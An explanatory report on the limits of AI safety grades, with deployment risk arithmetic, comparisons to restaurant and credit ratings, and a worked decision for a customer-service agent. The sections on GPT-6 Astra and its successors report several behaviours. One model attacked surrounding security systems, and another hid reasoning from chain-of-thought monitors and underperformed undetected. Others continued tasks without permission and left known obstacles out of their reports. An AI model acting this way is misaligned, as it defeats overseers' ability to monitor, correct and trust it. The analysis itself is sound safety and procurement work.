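Many buyers first see a grade in a vendor's advertising. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow a company to advertise a system's official top-level grade, but it must name the system and give the benchmark's full name, version and language, as well as the date it retrieved the result. These details matter because a grade for English doesn't cover a chatbot that will answer in Norwegian, and a system graded Very Good on one version may get only a Good on the next.

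Companies may compare an AILuminate result only with others from the same benchmark, version and language, so a vendor can't advertise that its AILuminate grade of Good beats a rival's RiskRubric grade of C. Anyone who combines several AILuminate results and publishes the total has to cite each official result and describe the method. MLCommons doesn't sanction these composites, and nobody may present them as official.

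The guidelines also forbid anyone to publish unofficial results, including those from the practice tests and demonstration prompts. This prevents a vendor from passing off a good practice result as a grade. But it would also prevent an independent researcher from publishing a bad result for the same product, even though buyers might find that result useful.

MLCommons disclaims responsibility for any service that people choose to use, or not to use, because of its content. Such disclaimers are common, so a buyer who relies on a grade shouldn't expect the issuer to share the loss if the product fails.

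### What a model's grade leaves out

A model's grade measures how it responds in a test. The harm from a bad response also depends on who uses the product, what tools and data the model can access, what it can do without permission, how many people it serves, and whether anyone monitors it. Catteddu acknowledges that assessing the model alone misses much of what an attacker could target. RiskRubric's new version therefore tests agents on whole tasks and tool servers on how well they resist abuse.

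Suppose an online shop lets a model issue refunds, and some customers try to trick it. A rough estimate of the cost is

yearly loss = attempts × success rate × share of successes that monitoring misses × loss per success

With 1,000 attempts a year, a 10% success rate like model P's, refunds of $200 and no monitoring, the shop loses $20,000. Monitoring that catches half of the bad refunds in time would halve the loss. If the shop used Q, which lets through 40% of attacks, but limited refunds to $50, it would also lose $20,000 without monitoring. In practice, the success rates would differ, because tricking a model into a refund isn't the same as getting it to answer a forbidden question. But a grade for the model could cover at most the success rate, and the loss also depends on the number of attempts, the monitoring and the refund size.

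The severity of an error can matter more than its frequency. A wrong opening time from a library chatbot wastes a journey, while a wrong dosage from a hospital's assistant could kill someone. Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* describes a method that starts with the worst outcome, considers the system's capabilities and context, and then assigns one of three risk levels, which is matched to a library of more than 240 controls. Low-risk systems need only basic precautions, while high-risk agents, such as those in healthcare, must meet the strictest governance and validation requirements. This seems better than starting with the model's grade, because a company needs to know what could go wrong before it can know what grade it needs.

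### Hosted models and downloadable models

The way a developer releases a model can reverse its place in a ranking. As a hosted service, P blocks nine attacks in ten, which makes it the best defended of the three invented models. If its developer publishes the weights, users can remove those safeguards, and P becomes the most dangerous because it has the most hazardous knowledge.

A hosted model's weights can also leak. Let s be the share of attackers who have a copy without safeguards, and suppose that every attack on such a copy succeeds. The earlier product of knowledge and attack success then becomes

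exposure = knowledge × (attack success rate + s × (1 − attack success rate))

| Attackers with an unprotected copy | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.085 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| all | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Lower values are better. P is the safest model when fewer than about 10% of attackers have an unprotected copy, and the most dangerous when more than about 52% do. The exact thresholds and the order of P and Q depend on whether the issuer corrects the knowledge exam for guessing. With or without the correction, P is safer than R as a hosted service but more dangerous as a free download, so no single grade can rank the two correctly for both uses.

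No published experiment seems to have tested how people read AI safety grades. Researchers could run a simple one with these models by showing half of a group of purchasing staff only a letter grade for each model, and the other half the separate results as well. Everyone would then choose one model for a hosted service and one for public download. If the people who saw only letters usually chose the same model for both, they would be inferring more from the letter than it can support.

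### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Two decisions at OpenAI in 2026 show how a developer can act on specific findings without an overall grade. The first concerned GPT-6 Astra, which in September became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
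- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer, starting from a single file that the browser opened. These findings matter more than the perfect score because they closely match the first condition.

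The Critical rating required OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards, and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it did so. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra was therefore more capable of causing harm but less likely to do so, at least in these tests. An issuer that inverted Astra's perfect ExploitBench score to 0 and averaged it with the refusal rate would have given the model about 46 out of 100.

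OpenAI chose to release Astra generally but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. A single pass line couldn't have produced this decision, because the model was approved for most uses and restricted for one. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and outsiders can question whether its safeguards are strong enough. The model's 91.5% refusal rate means that about one jailbreak attempt in twelve got past its own refusals, although filters and monitoring might have stopped some of them.

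OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, reported that Astra was better than Sol in several ways and clearly worse in one. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. It also refused fewer harmless requests and handled unsafe ones better. But its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check for signs of misbehaviour, was less reliable as evidence. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected.

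OpenAI notes that these findings come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra does this without being told to. But a company that plans to supervise an agent by reading its reasoning would have good reason to care more about this decline than about all the improvements. In an average, the improvements would probably have outweighed the decline.

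### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The second decision was against release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says that the model didn't quite meet the bar for staying within its authority or for telling users what work it had done. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

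GPT-6.1 had also improved in some ways. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Jain explains the trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult. An agent isn't much use if it asks permission at every obstacle, but if it never stops, it may go around one that someone put there on purpose.

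The company's next release makes the bar harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months after OpenAI dropped its predecessor. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on "blocker deception".

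OpenAI shelved one model partly because of how it reported on its work, then released the next one with a similar kind of weakness. The two decisions could be consistent, since the weakness may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2, and the problem with GPT-6.1's scope may have decided the matter. But Jain described the bar only as "extremely high", so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied it equally to both. A decision based on specific findings can be better informed than one based on a grade, but it can still be difficult to hold anyone accountable for it.

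### New York's restaurant grades

Other fields have used grades for much longer. New York City has required restaurants to display a letter grade since 2010. Inspectors add up points for violations, and a total of 0 to 13 earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. A restaurant that misses an A gets a second inspection before it has to display a grade.

The city's inspection data show far more restaurants at 12 or 13 points than at 14 or 15. Kitchens have no natural reason to cluster there, so the boundary seems to affect the scores. Inspectors may overlook a minor violation that would make a restaurant lose its A, and owners have more reason to dispute a point if it would change their letter. Daniel Ho's 2012 article *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. It found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and that a New York restaurant's score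 did not predict its next one well.

Issuers of AI grades could check for clustering too. RiskRubric's scores from September 2025 would be a good baseline, since its backers had only just suggested a minimum of 75. If a later table had a hundred models at 75 or 76 and only twenty at 73 or 74, the minimum would be the most likely explanation. Developers would probably cause the cluster, by improving a model until it passed and then stopping. The evaluator would be a less likely cause than an inspector is, because an inspector can see that a total is close to 14, while an automatic evaluator that judges one response at a time has no access to the total.

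It is also uncertain whether restaurant grades made anyone healthier. Los Angeles introduced them in 1998, and in 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that they had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, compared with the rest of California. In 2019, Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found that this result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before Los Angeles began grading, and nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Researchers who study AI grades will also have to separate the effect of the grades from other changes, and they will have worse data.

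### Credit ratings in US rules

Credit ratings did far more damage when used as gates, because regulators had written them into law. Under a 2001 US rule, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage-backed securities with one of the two highest ratings. The lower requirement applied whatever the bank's own staff thought of the loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

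In 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to replace their requirements to rely on credit ratings with other standards of creditworthiness. Under the new rules for national banks, a bank can still consult ratings, but it has to establish for itself that a borrower is unlikely to default and will probably pay in full and on time.

Credit ratings differ from AI safety grades in important ways. The firms that issued the securities paid for the ratings, a more direct conflict of interest than most AI graders have, and US regulators haven't given AI grades a comparable legal role. But both can expose many users to the same mistake. If a thousand companies require the same grade, they may end up with the same few models, and a weakness the grader missed would then affect all of them at once.

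The replacement rules suggest a useful standard for AI buyers too. A company can consult a model's grade, but it should be able to justify its deployment decision without the grade.

### A worked decision for a customer-service agent

A buyer can meet that standard in seven steps: state the use, name the results that would rule a model out, read the parts of the grade, check its date and version, test the model in context, record the reasons, and set conditions for review. Suppose a phone company wants an AI agent to handle 20,000 customer chats a month. The agent will look up bills, give refunds of up to $200 and replace lost SIM cards.

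The company first writes down how it will use the agent and the worst thing that could happen. In this case, a thief could persuade the agent to move a customer's phone number to a new SIM card, and then receive the security codes that the customer's bank texts to that number. Wrong answers about prices will be much more common, but the company can correct those later.

Before looking at any model's results, the team lists what would disqualify an agent:

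- it shows one customer's data to another in any test
- it moves a number without an identity check in any test
- hidden instructions change what it does in more than 5% of attempts
- it refuses or abandons more than 10% of ordinary requests

The timing matters because a team can easily find reasons for an exception afterwards, as xAI did for its programming model. The last limit stops the team from choosing an agent that is safe only because it does nothing. It also reflects Jain's trade-off, since the easiest way to meet the other three limits is to make the agent give up more often.

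The team then reads the separate results for P, Q and R. All three pass on a composite score that gives ordinary violations 60% of the weight. For this job, resistance to attack matters most, because thieves will try to trick the agent. Knowledge of chemistry hardly matters, since the model will run on its developer's servers and its tools affect only phone accounts. Six in ten attacks succeed against R and four in ten against Q, so the team continues with P.

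None of P's results concern phone accounts. To find other gaps, the team can consult the list of agent risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. The list includes tool misuse, access control violations, manipulation of an agent's memory, and untraceability. From the last item, the team can see that it needs to log every action the agent takes, which it could not have learned from any grade for the model.

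Next, the team checks when the issuer tested P and which version it used. If the grade is for version 1.2 and the developer now sells version 1.4, the team should look for a newer result or rely more on its own tests. Moyal says that RiskRubric rescans models when a new version comes out and re-evaluates all of them every month, which should keep its grades current. Developers' own reports can change too. For example, OpenAI's (2026) change log for the GPT-6 Astra system card includes results from updated versions of its tests.

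The test in context uses a copy of the real system with invented customers. If one chat in a thousand is an attempt to take over an account, the agent will face 240 attempts a year. With P's general attack success rate of 10%, about 24 would succeed. To expect fewer than one success a year, the company needs a rate below 1 in 240, or about 0.4%. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence would take about 720 test attacks with no successes.

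No model in the comparison comes close, so the company changes the agent's permissions. The account system will now replace a SIM card only after the customer enters a code sent to their registered email address. Ordinary software checks the code, so a thief who fools the model still can't move the number without the code. The team also lowers the refund limit to $50. Both changes probably do more for customers than switching to a model with a better grade would.

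The team then runs its tests and records the results with the reasons for its decision:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Use | English chats, 20,000 a month, with access to bills, refunds up to $50 and SIM replacement after a code check |
| Model | P, version 1.4, on its developer's servers |
| Attempts to take over an account | 0 of 720 succeeded |
| Customer data shown to the wrong person | never, in any test |
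| Hidden instructions | 6 of 300 succeeded (2%, limit 5%) |
| Ordinary requests refused or abandoned | 30 of 500 (6%, limit 10%) |
| Accepted weakness | 12 of 400 refund tricks succeeded (3%) |
| Decision | deploy, with a log of every action |
| Review | in six months, or earlier if a condition below applies |

With 50 attempted refund tricks a month, the accepted weakness would cost about $75 a month, which the company can easily afford. The test for hidden instructions had only 300 attempts, so its 95% interval extends to about 4.3%, only slightly below the limit. Real thieves will also invent attacks the team hasn't thought of, so the result of 0 out of 720 applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried.

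The company will review the decision early if the developer changes the model, anyone adds a tool or raises the refund limit, traffic doubles, or a thief takes over a single account. A change in how the company uses the model matters as much as a change in the model. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A company that moved from a chat window to such an agent would be making a new decision, even though the model's name and grade stayed the same.

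An upgrade can also cause a new problem in an existing use. If the phone company's agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, switching to GPT-6.2 would be a good reason to retest how it reports on its work. An agent that leaves out an obstacle might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment has failed.

### Buyers without a security team

A dental practice with six employees can't do all this, because it has no copy of its booking system to attack and nobody who could write 720 attacks. Digital IT News' *RiskRubric.ai Introduces AI Model Risk Leaderboard* quotes a promise of free assessments so that "organizations of all sizes" can make informed decisions. In the ReversingLabs article, Arnault Chazareix of the security company GitGuardian says that most people now do "nothing" and that RiskRubric is probably better than that.

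Using a safety grade seems reasonable as long as it only helps a small buyer, such as a medical practice, choose between products it would have considered anyway. The practice can use the grade to drop the weakest models from its list, and the sub-ratings to look for a bad result in the area it cares about most, such as patients' privacy. It shouldn't pay much more for a model graded 86 than for one graded 82. The grade does harm if it leads the practice to connect the model to patient records that it would otherwise have kept separate.

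Small buyers usually get a finished product, so they also need to know which model it contains. A practice buying an appointment assistant, for example, can ask the vendor for the exact model version, what the product can do without a person's approval, and when someone last tested the whole system. Asking is free, and it is a bad sign if the vendor can't answer. Even without testing the assistant, the practice can limit the damage from its mistakes by having a receptionist confirm the appointments it suggests.

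Several small buyers could also share the cost of a proper test. If 500 dental practices use the same booking assistant, their trade association could pay $20,000 to test the complete product, which comes to $40 per practice. The association could publish a grade for that product in that use, which would leave its members far less to check themselves than a grade for the model alone.
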